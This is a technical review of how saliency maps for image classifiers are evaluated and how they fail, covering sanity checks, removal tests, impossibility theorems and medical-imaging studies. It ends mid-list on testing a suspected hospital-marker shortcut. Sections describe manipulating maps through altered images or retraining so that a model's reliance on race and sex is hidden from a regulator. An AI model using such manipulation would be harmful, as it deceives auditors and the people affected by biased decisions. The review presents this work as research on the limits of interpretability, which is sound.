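Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounds the test. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a good map of the trained network and a map of a random one could both highlight it. Their similarity would then be weak evidence about the method.

They therefore designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the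 trained network, but both photographs for a random network.

So guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld compared only this method and the plain gradient, using example maps. Even so, for an ordinary photograph of one centred object, guided backpropagation may still give nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. A method scores better the less its map resembles the original after the weights are reset. Random noise lowers that resemblance, so a noisy method can score better than a cleaner one merely because it is noisy.

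Their other objection is that part of the map should stay the same when upper layers are reset. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the upper layers can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map leaves it dark before and after the reset. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two equally large groups of inputs, one ten times as strong as the other. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most about 3%. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry values past each reset layer. When the researchers reset individual layers of a ResNet-34, its logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones.

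They also compared the randomisation test with one that blurs the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and records how far the prediction falls. Guided backpropagation did worse than the plain gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients on the randomisation test, but clearly beat all three on the blurring test. The researchers acknowledge that the blurring test is also flawed, because it shows the network partly unrealistic images.

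Neither reply disputes that a map should depend on the network. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check for that dependence. Even then, results can vary with how the weights are randomised, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021).

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

A more direct test needs a network with a region known to have no effect. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built one from VGG16 in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They removed the last max-pooling step, which left a final grid of 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer. Only the top five rows could then affect the output.

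The fifth row's receptive fields reach down to pixel row 170 of 224, so the last 54 rows, 24% of the image, cannot change any logit. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

The researchers made two sets of 100 images, each showing two animals of the same kind with one of them mostly in the unused strip. The first set joined parts of real photographs, and the second used an image generator. They scored each map by the square root of the sum of squared values in the strip, divided by the same quantity for the whole map, as a percentage:

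| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

These percentages are not shares of the map's total, so a uniform map would score 49% (the square root of 0.24) rather than 24%. Grad-CAM put much less in the strip than a uniform map would, but it should have put nothing there. Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map, which is unsurprising because it ignores the network's output.

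The error occurs because each channel has a single weight, as with the two butterflies in Rao and colleagues' test. A channel that detects ears gets its weight because of the upper animal, but the weight applies to the lower one too. HiResCAM avoids the error because the gradient is zero at every cell that cannot affect the output. LayerCAM should avoid it for the same reason, though Taimeskhanov and colleagues left that method for future work.

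HiResCAM makes the opposite mistake in this network. Its enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, but only 24% of the image has no effect on the output. Pixels in the other 37% can affect the output because they lie in the receptive fields of the top five rows of cells. The map is blank there because it assigns each cell's value only to the pixels directly beneath that cell. So even a map with an exact meaning on the grid can leave out pixels that the network uses.

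Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result about untrained networks. It covers a network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer, with random weights except that those for the lower half of the grid are zero. If the convolutional layer has V channels, with V above 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at a cell is at least

(V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/16π) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖

Here h × w is the size of the grid before pooling, and h′ × w′ is its size afterwards. The constant τ is the standard deviation of the random weights, and ‖m‖ measures the overall brightness of the patch of pixels that the cell is computed from. The bound is the same whether or not the network can use the cell.

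In such a random network, a channel's Grad-CAM weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so an active cell is above zero in half of these networks, and the final ReLU sets it to zero in the other half. The expected value is positive because the ReLU removes the negative values, so this result does not show that every such network highlights the unused area.

The trained network is better evidence, but it is only one network, and the images were difficult by design. When the unused strip contains an animal of the predicted class, that animal activates the same channels that support the prediction. The error also depends on the architecture, and it does not occur at the last layer of a network with average pooling, such as a ResNet.

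### Changing the map by changing the image

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely noticeable changes to photographs that changed the maps to whatever the researchers chose. For example, a photograph of a dog could get the map of a photograph of a cat.

Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, h(x′) its map, h* the desired map and g the network's output. The method adjusts the pixels of x′ to reduce

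‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The first term moves the map towards the desired one, the second keeps the output steady, and γ balances the two. The map is computed from gradients, so adjusting the pixels to change it requires second derivatives. A ReLU has no useful second derivative, so the researchers temporarily replaced it with softplus, a smooth approximation, and then tested the resulting image on the original network.

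In one study, researchers altered 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six methods so that the maps for a VGG-16 network would match target maps they had chosen. The methods included the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but not Grad-CAM. The new maps closely resembled the targets, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001.

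A function with one input, such as a score of 5 + 0.001 sin(1000x), shows how this is possible. The score always stays between 4.999 and 5.001, but its gradient is 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 0.00314, even though the score is about 5 at both points.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. The images that give the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface curves sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient through a large angle. For a softplus network, they prove that the change in the normalised gradient between two points on the surface is at most β · C · d, where d is the distance between them along the surface, C depends on the network's weights, and β sets how sharply softplus bends. Computing the map with a small β, around 1, largely restored the original maps. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed many more passes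 through the network.

The plain gradient map of an altered photograph gives the correct slope of the network's output at that image, but the slope doesn't necessarily show which regions the network uses. If two photographs look identical and get the same output, a person would expect one explanation to fit both.

### Changing the map by changing the network

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, left the images unchanged and retrained the network with an extra loss term that rewards misleading maps. Their motivating example is a developer who hides a model's bias from a regulator. On an income-prediction dataset, they trained a network whose LRP map no longer showed that it relied on race and sex, while its accuracy stayed essentially the same.

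In image networks, one penalty moved the map's highlights to the edges of the picture. Another dimmed the pixels that had been brightest in the map, and a third shifted the map's centre of mass. The table shows what percentage of Grad-CAM maps for 10,000 ImageNet photographs met the researchers' own threshold for a successful manipulation.

| Network | Map moved to frame | Brightest pixels dimmed | Centre shifted | Top-1 accuracy before | Top-1 accuracy after |
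|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 96.0% | 81.0% | 72.4% | 70.6–72.1% |
| ResNet50 | 97.3% | 99.9% | 67.3% | 76.1% | 74.2–74.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.8% | 98.3% | 72.7% | 74.4% | 72.4–73.7% |

Swapping the maps of two classes was harder. On collages of elephants and fire engines, 76% of ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps for elephants and 87.5% of those for fire engines met the threshold. On DenseNet121, the swap almost always failed.

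Heo and colleagues tested whether retraining had changed what a network relies on, which would make its new map right. They used the DenseNet121 they had retrained to dim the brightest pixels in its map, and disturbed parts of each photograph in order of importance. The original and retrained networks responded almost identically when the order came from the original map. Following the new map's order had a smaller effect than following a random one. The retrained network apparently still used the old regions, although its new map highlighted others.

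The ResNet50 result suggests where such an error can come from. Heo and colleagues used the network's last block, which is followed only by average pooling and one linear layer. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's map at this block splits the logit exactly among the cells, apart from a constant factor and the bias. So if the map highlights the frame, the cells along the frame contribute much of the logit.

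A map that highlights cells near the frame can mislead in at least two ways. Those cells may carry information about an object in the middle, because their receptive fields are large. Or they may add the same amount to every logit, which has no effect on the probabilities, as in Lerma and Lucas's altered network. Switching to HiResCAM would not help in either case, because it gives the same map as Grad-CAM at this layer.

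Comparing the maps with those from a second method can sometimes reveal the tampering. Tampering that targeted Grad-CAM on ResNet50 had a success rate of at most 5.3% against LRP at the same layer. But shifting the centre of Grad-CAM's maps on VGG19 also shifted 66.3% of the LRP maps, so agreement between the two methods doesn't rule out tampering.

High accuracy doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation, because it constrains a network only on realistic images. The theoretical argument in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) starts from the premise that realistic images form a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A function's slopes in directions leading away from that surface can be changed arbitrarily without changing its values on the surface. Two classifiers could therefore agree on every realistic photograph and still have very different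 gradient maps.

These experiments show that good predictions don't guarantee accurate maps. Maps of ordinary networks may not usually be this wrong, because ordinary training neither penalizes accurate maps nor rewards misleading ones.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. Let Φ_j be the importance that a method gives to feature j, such as one pixel value. The method is complete if, for every model f and input x,

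Σ_j Φ_j = f(x) − (average of f over the baseline)

The baseline is a reference input, such as a black image, or a set of inputs. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the same importance as it would if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, have both properties.

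Suppose a model f has one feature, with a current value of 1 and a baseline of 0. Completeness then requires the feature's importance to be f(1) − f(0). As the feature goes from 0 to 1, one model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's rises to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. The importance is 1 for both models, but raising the feature slightly from its current value increases the first output and lowers the second. A third model's output might rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0, which would give the feature an importance of zero even though the output is sensitive to it.

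The theorem extends this to models with many features under two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the small range around x that the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave one way near x and another way elsewhere. ReLU networks of a reasonable size meet this second assumption, but linear models don't.

The theorem then implies that no rule for reading the importances can be guaranteed to beat a random guess about how the model behaves near x, including whether raising a feature increases the output or whether the feature has any effect there. This standard is strict, because a rule has to work for every model in the class. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average in experiments with eight datasets, including images. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on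 many altered inputs.

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It gives correct answers to such questions for very small changes, but can be wrong for larger ones.

CAM-type methods seem to fall outside the theorem too. The values from Grad-CAM, LayerCAM, Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM don't generally add up to a difference in the output. Those from CAM and HiResCAM do in some networks, if CAM's map is divided by the number of cells and the ReLU is left out. But these networks have only a linear step after the target layer, and the theorem's second assumption excludes linear models. The theorem would cover integrated gradients at a middle layer for the part of the network above that layer, provided this part is rich enough. A method outside the theorem can still be unreliable, as Grad-CAM fails in practice for other reasons.

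*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on rankings of features that carry overlapping information. If two features are nearly interchangeable, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another may produce an equally good model that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between runs, so a stable ranking has to be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked.

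The paper examines decision trees and other simple models rather than heatmaps, but the same conflict could arise in images because neighbouring pixels also carry overlapping information. Maps from two training runs could then differ without either being wrong. One of the paper's two families of remedies uses an ensemble of models. Combining the layers of one network does not replace an ensemble, because all the layers come from the same training run.

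### Which errors would averaging over layers reduce?

None of the experiments above tested a map that combines several layers, so we have to infer the answer from how the errors arise. Averaging reduces errors that appear in different places at different layers, but not errors that appear in the same place at every layer. For example, if five maps each have a speck of 1 at a different position and 0 elsewhere, the mean lowers every speck to 0.2. If all five maps have a value of 0.4 in the same unused region, the mean there is still 0.4.

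The error that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found is probably of the second kind. At every layer, Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight, and the filters respond to the lower animal. The exact values would vary between layers, but there is no particular reason to expect averaging the maps to remove the error. Multiplying them wouldn't reliably remove it either, because a product is zero only if at least one of its factors is zero.

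With LayerCAM or HiResCAM, combining layers could correct the opposite mistake, the blank area over pixels that the network does use. In the restricted VGG16, the gradient is nonzero only in the top five rows of the last grid, which lie over pixel rows 1 to 80. The filter sizes determine how far down it can reach at earlier layers:

| Layer | Lowest pixel row with a possible nonzero gradient |
|---|---|
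| End of fifth group | 80 |
| End of fourth group | 128 |
| End of third group | 152 |
| End of second group | 164 |
| End of first group | 168 |
| Image | 170 |

A mean or maximum of these maps could therefore show evidence between rows 80 and 170 while highlighting almost none of the unused strip. A product, as in RefineCAM, could not show that evidence, because the last map is zero in those rows.

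Combining layers might also make tampering harder when only the last layer is targeted, because the altered map has just a fifth of the weight in a plain mean of five maps. The closest experimental evidence comes from SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the image rather than over layers. Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10% of VGG19's top-5 accuracy to get a convincing false SmoothGrad map, compared with around 1% for their main manipulations. But a developer who knew how the combined map was computed could include it in the penalty.

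Averaging the single-layer maps also would not remove the effect of an arbitrary amount that the network adds to every logit. All the maps use the same logit as their target, so the remedy is still to change the target.

Adding early layers could make a map do worse on the randomisation test. Grad-CAM maps from early layers tend to show edges whatever the class, and those edges can remain visible when the weights are random. A combined map might then look convincing even for a network that has learned nothing. Randomising the network's weights and recomputing the combined map would test this.

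## How can a map be checked, and does it help people find what a network relies on?

The most direct way to check a map is to remove the pixels it highlights and run the network again. If the map is right, the class score should fall more than it would after removing other pixels. But something has to replace the removed pixels, and the network responds to the replacement too.

### What fills the gap

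*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this problem can be. The researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that classified 76.7% of the intact photographs correctly got only 0.5% of the altered ones right. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen such images.

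Deletion and insertion, the removal scores used earlier to compare combined maps, do not separate two effects. A steep fall in the class probability may mean that the removed pixels mattered, or only that the altered image was unlike the images the network was trained on.

The size of the patches also affects the result. Deleting scattered pixels can leave a cat's ear easy to recognise from the pixels in between, while deleting a solid block of the same total area removes the ear.

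The choice of class also affects the result of a removal test. For the tiger shark that a network labelled "hammerhead", the map highlighted the tail. If the map is correct, removing the tail should lower the probability of "hammerhead", but it may raise the probability of "tiger shark". A test that tracks the true class would then count the correct map as wrong.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution is called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

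1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from random weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy counts as a better score for the map method because it suggests that the method found the informative pixels. The networks have now been trained on images with gaps, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar input.

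The test takes a lot of computation, because Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets from three collections of photographs and trained five networks on each. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random choice, whatever share of pixels was removed. SmoothGrad, which averages noisy gradients, did no better than random. But squaring each noisy gradient before averaging, or taking the variance instead of the mean, did much better than random.

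Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but it was among the best methods on CIFAR-10 in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). The second paper suggests that Grad-CAM may have benefited from the smoothness of its maps. After smoothing, the maps from that paper's own method scored about as well as Grad-CAM's.

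A more basic limitation of ROAR is that it never tests the network that the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR's scores come from a series of retrained networks, so they reflect which features are informative in the dataset more than which features the original network relies on.

This matters most when a network has learned a shortcut, a cue that goes with the class in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. For example, a network might detect pneumonia only from a marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A correct map would highlight only the marker. ROAR would remove the marker from every X-ray and train new networks, which would learn to use the lungs instead. Their accuracy would stay high, so the correct map would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant cue is gone, which is partly why they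 remove several different shares of the pixels.

### The shape of the gap

When a map follows an object closely, removing the pixels it highlights leaves a gap in the shape of that object. Srinivas and Fleuret noted in their FullGrad paper that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much a mask's shape reveals about an image's class. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only black and white masks that showed which pixels a map method had selected. For one method, the network's accuracy was almost 80%, compared with 85% for networks given the full photographs.

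The leak keeps accuracy high after the most important pixels are removed, which makes a good map look bad. If the test removes the least important pixels first, high accuracy indicates a good map, so the same leak makes the map look better. When Rong and colleagues ranked eight map methods using each order of removal, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01.

They therefore designed a filler that is harder to recognise. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

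x = (1/6) × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the new value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot detect the filled-in pixels by their regularity.

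The table shows how well the rankings of the eight methods agreed with each filler, measured by rank correlation.

| Rankings compared | Average colour | New filler |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
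| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new filler, retraining hardly changed the rankings, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining step. They call their test ROAD, for "remove and debias". It took 33 seconds for one map method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. ROAD also avoids the problem with the hospital marker, because it tests the original network rather than a retrained one.

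The filler works best for small gaps. If the map covers a whole lung, averaging inwards from the edges produces a smooth grey area that no real X-ray contains.

### Why blurry maps score well

Two removal tests can agree because they share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found such a bias, which affects both ROAR and ROAD. They first compared two ways of removing pixels at random from the bird photographs in CUB-200. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks.

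| Pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle would score far better than the scattered pixels as an explanation under ROAR, even though neither choice uses the network. Removing scattered pixels leaves nearby ones that show much the same thing, but removing a rectangle can take out a bird's whole head.

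Song and colleagues then blurred maps from several methods. In 81 comparisons across three datasets, blurring improved the average ROAR score 76 times and the average ROAD score 78 times. Blurring uses only the map itself, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, it cannot add information about the network.

Some improvements may be real despite the theorem. Blurring can average out noise, which may make the order of the pixels more accurate even though the map holds less information overall. The random rectangle is stronger evidence of a bias because it had no information about the network.

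Blurring made no consistent difference to Grad-CAM's scores, since its maps are already coarse. A removal test deletes compact blobs when it uses a last-layer map, but may delete thin edges and scattered specks when it uses an early or combined map. Comparisons between layers therefore need caution, because the last-layer map could score better for its shape alone. Scoring both maps at the same level of blur would make the comparison fairer.

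### A fake map with excellent scores

Some removal scores can reward a map that contains no information at all. Average Drop multiplies the photograph by the map, so that dark areas of the map become black, and measures how much the class probability falls. If Y is the probability for the full photograph and O the probability for the masked one, the drop is

max(0, Y − O) / Y

A fall from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, is a drop of 25%. Average Increase is the percentage of photographs whose masked version gets a higher probability than the original.

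Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed the weakness of these two scores with a map they call Fake-CAM. It is 1 everywhere except in the top left cell, where it is 0. Multiplying a photograph by this map barely changes the photograph, so the probability hardly falls. These are some of the results for VGG-16 on the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set.

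| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.2% | 45.5% | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.4% | 5.9% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Score-CAM | 26.1% | 24.8% | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The deletion test exposed Fake-CAM on all six networks in the study. The insertion test was less reliable, because Fake-CAM beat Grad-CAM on one of the six, VGG-16.

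Poppi and colleagues combined three measures into one score, ADCC, to penalise such maps. It is the harmonic mean of coherency (how similar the map stays when it is recomputed on the photograph masked by the original map), 1 − complexity (the map's average brightness) and 1 − Average Drop. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is close to zero.

A slightly different fake map also gets a high ADCC. Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. It dims the photograph evenly, which may lower the network's confidence only a little. Coherency is 1, because the fake map never changes, and complexity is 0.5. If the Average Drop is 10%, the ADCC is 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.9) = 0.73. In Poppi and colleagues' tests, Grad-CAM scored between 0.70 and 0.78 on the five networks other than VGG-16.

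ROAD and ARCC each gave both fakes low scores. ARCC, the score from the earlier comparison of shallow layers, is ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop. However, researchers still use the weaker measures. Cai repeats the warning about Fake-CAM and calls for better measures, but relies mainly on ADCC and two other scores based on changes in confidence.

### Seven methods on breast scans

The choice of filler also matters in medical imaging. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested it on a public set of 1,022 breast MRI scans. Each scan shows one breast and is classed as no lesion, benign or malignant. They split the scans by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing.

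Their network is a transformer, which divides each slice of a scan into patches and then combines the slices. It classified 57% of the test scans correctly. It was best at separating malignant scans from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The comparison covered seven map methods. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM work much as they do in convolutional networks, with the transformer's patches in place of grid cells. Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout combine the transformer's internal attention weights with gradients. Last-layer attention and Attention Rollout use attention weights alone, so they have no target class.

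For the deletion test, Poolpol and colleagues removed patches in steps of 5%, starting with the most important. They did this in four ways: painting the patches black, painting them white, filling them with the darkest value in the scan, and attention masking, which leaves the image unchanged but prevents the transformer from using the chosen patches. The table gives the deletion scores, where lower is better, for the methods that have a target class.

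| Method | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (one version) | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The best map beat a random order by only 0.009 with black patches, but by 0.176 with attention masking. The black and white values were far outside the range of the test scans, so patches of either colour probably disturbed the network wherever they were placed.

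In Poolpol and colleagues' table, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the first two places whichever filler replaced the removed patches, and the small differences between the two are well within the margins of error. The filler mainly changed how clearly any method beat chance. The table therefore supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the rankings depend strongly on how the patches are removed. The order of the weaker methods is less certain, partly because the paper gives GMAR's score with attention masking as 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another.

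Other test settings changed the order of the top methods only slightly. With attention masking, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, 0.637, followed by Gradient Attention Rollout at 0.621. A random order of patches scored 0.505. When the researchers counted only the first 30% of the deleted patches, Gradient Attention Rollout came first. HiResCAM trailed Grad-CAM on all these measures, but the proof that HiResCAM is faithful doesn't cover transformers, so these results don't contradict it.

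To compare the targeted methods fairly with the two that have no target, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the score for a random order. The two methods without a target, last-layer attention and Attention Rollout, scored 0.407 and 0.413. The researchers infer that the targeted methods' advantage comes partly from information about the class. But the averaged maps also used absolute gradients instead of a ReLU, which may explain some of Grad-CAM's decline.

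A reader could not have predicted these scores by looking at the maps. In the malignant example, all the targeted methods highlighted the lesion, although their scores differed widely. In an example without a lesion, the two best methods produced noticeably different maps.

The study covers one task and one fairly inaccurate network. Poolpol and colleagues reasonably argue that a faithful map should reflect how a network produces its predictions even when they are poor, but the ranking might still be different for a better network. The study's preferred test also doesn't carry over to convolutional networks, because their filters run over every position and can't skip a patch, so a removed patch always has to be replaced with a filler.

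### When the map should miss the object

Good overlap with an object can be a sign that the map is wrong. For the network that recognises trains by their tracks, a map that neatly outlined the train would highlight the wrong part of the image.

Localisation scores therefore test faithfulness only if the experimenters know which region the network uses. Domeniconi and colleagues arranged this by placing geometric shapes on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes used the same backgrounds, so the background could not help the networks tell the classes apart, yet they classified about 99% of the test images correctly. A map that highlighted the background was very probably wrong. Of the scores they compared on these images, Average Drop correlated most weakly with how well a map matched the shape.

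Real scans come with no such guarantee. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, studied 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour. Radiologists had outlined each tumour. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to identify the tumour type, once normally and once with an extra training term called contrastive Grad-CAM consistency (CGC).

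CGC trains the network on pairs made up of a scan and a flipped or cropped copy. The training rewards the network when the copy's Grad-CAM map matches the original scan's map, flipped or cropped in the same way. It doesn't use the tumour outlines. These are the averages over five training runs, each tested on different patients.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
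| Maps with their brightest pixel in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

IROF divides the scan into small regions, here 70, and removes whole regions in order of importance. Both localisation measures improved with CGC, but the three removal scores gave mixed results. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the usual variation between the five rounds. Akter and colleagues conclude that studies should report localisation and faithfulness separately.

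The results support that advice, but CGC may still have changed what the network uses. The two columns describe different networks, and the removal scores test whether a map fits its own network. If CGC made the network rely more on the tumour, and Grad-CAM explained both networks equally well, localisation would improve but the removal scores could stay the same. Altering the tumours and the surrounding tissue in both networks' inputs would show whether the network trained with CGC relied more on the tumour.

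The results for pituitary tumours show why low overlap is hard to interpret. Both networks recognised over 94% of these tumours, but at most 13% of the maps had their brightest pixel inside the tumour. Akter and colleagues note that earlier researchers had predicted the tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour, including the anatomy visible in the chosen slices. A map that misses a pituitary tumour may therefore still correctly show what the network relied on.

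A map's overlap with the abnormality still matters to a radiologist who wants help finding it. Akter and colleagues say that medical imaging studies report large differences between map methods and limited agreement with the abnormalities that specialists mark. Saporta, Gui and colleagues published a benchmark in 2022 that compares maps with specialists' marks on chest X-rays. Software such as *Saliency-Bench* (2023) can measure both a map's alignment with human annotations and its faithfulness.

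### Can people find a shortcut they don't know about?

A map can pass every removal test and still not help the person reading it. The hardest case is a shortcut that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on images with artificial cues added and confirmed that the networks relied on those cues. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation, including attribution methods such as heatmaps, would reveal a cue to someone who didn't already know about it.

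The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A heatmap is badly suited to such a cue because it shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the background is blurred in every training photograph of a cat, a correct map might highlight the whole background, and a person would notice the room rather than the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, in which attribution methods indicated that a network relied on a cue it did not use. A printed marker on an X-ray seems likely to cause this error, because it is bright and has sharp edges. Adding early, edge-sensitive layers to a Grad-CAM map may make false alarms more common.

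*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to score different types of explanation on that task.

Results with human participants are mixed. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran experiments with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. The same attribution method helped people understand an AI system much more in some scenarios than in others. Colin and colleagues concluded that improving the existing methods would not be enough, and that people also need other kinds of information.

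Radiologists found the maps in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) useful for identifying pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, according to Poolpol and colleagues. The maps came from a transformer's attention weights. This is encouraging, but a doctor may find a map useful because it points to the right part of the lung, even if the network relied on something else.

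Researchers have also found useful leads in maps. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues used them to find understandable reasons for some of VGG-16's strange errors. Maps seem to help most when someone has a specific question and can test the answer in another way.

A recent sign language study shows how easily people can read too much into a map. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network that recognises 38 hand signs with 96.4% accuracy. They write that Grad-CAM, together with deletion, insertion and weight-randomisation checks, confirms that the predictions follow the signing hand.

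They also ran a harder test, on signs from six people who were not in the training data, and the network's accuracy was 85.2%. The gap suggests that the network partly relied on how particular people's hands looked in the training data. A map could not have shown this, because it highlights the hand whether the network uses the position of the fingers or the appearance of a particular person's hand.

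### Testing a suspected hospital marker

Suppose the maps of a pneumonia detector keep highlighting a printed marker in the corner of X-rays from hospital A. Most patients at hospital A have pneumonia, and few at hospital B do, so the network could be using the marker as a shortcut to predict pneumonia. The maps alone can't confirm this, but they suggest a hypothesis specific enough to test.

1. Write down the hypothesis, for example "hospital A's marker raises the network's score for pneumonia". Set aside the X-rays that suggested it and use new ones for the test.
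2. Replace hospital A's marker with hospital B's and leave everything else unchanged. This is better than painting over the marker, because the network has seen X-rays with either marker.
3. Make a control version of each X-ray by replacing a different region of the same size and shape, away from the lungs, with the same region of an X-ray from hospital B.
4. Make a second control by replacing the marker with a copy from another of hospital A's X-rays. This involves the same kind of editing but doesn't change the hospital.
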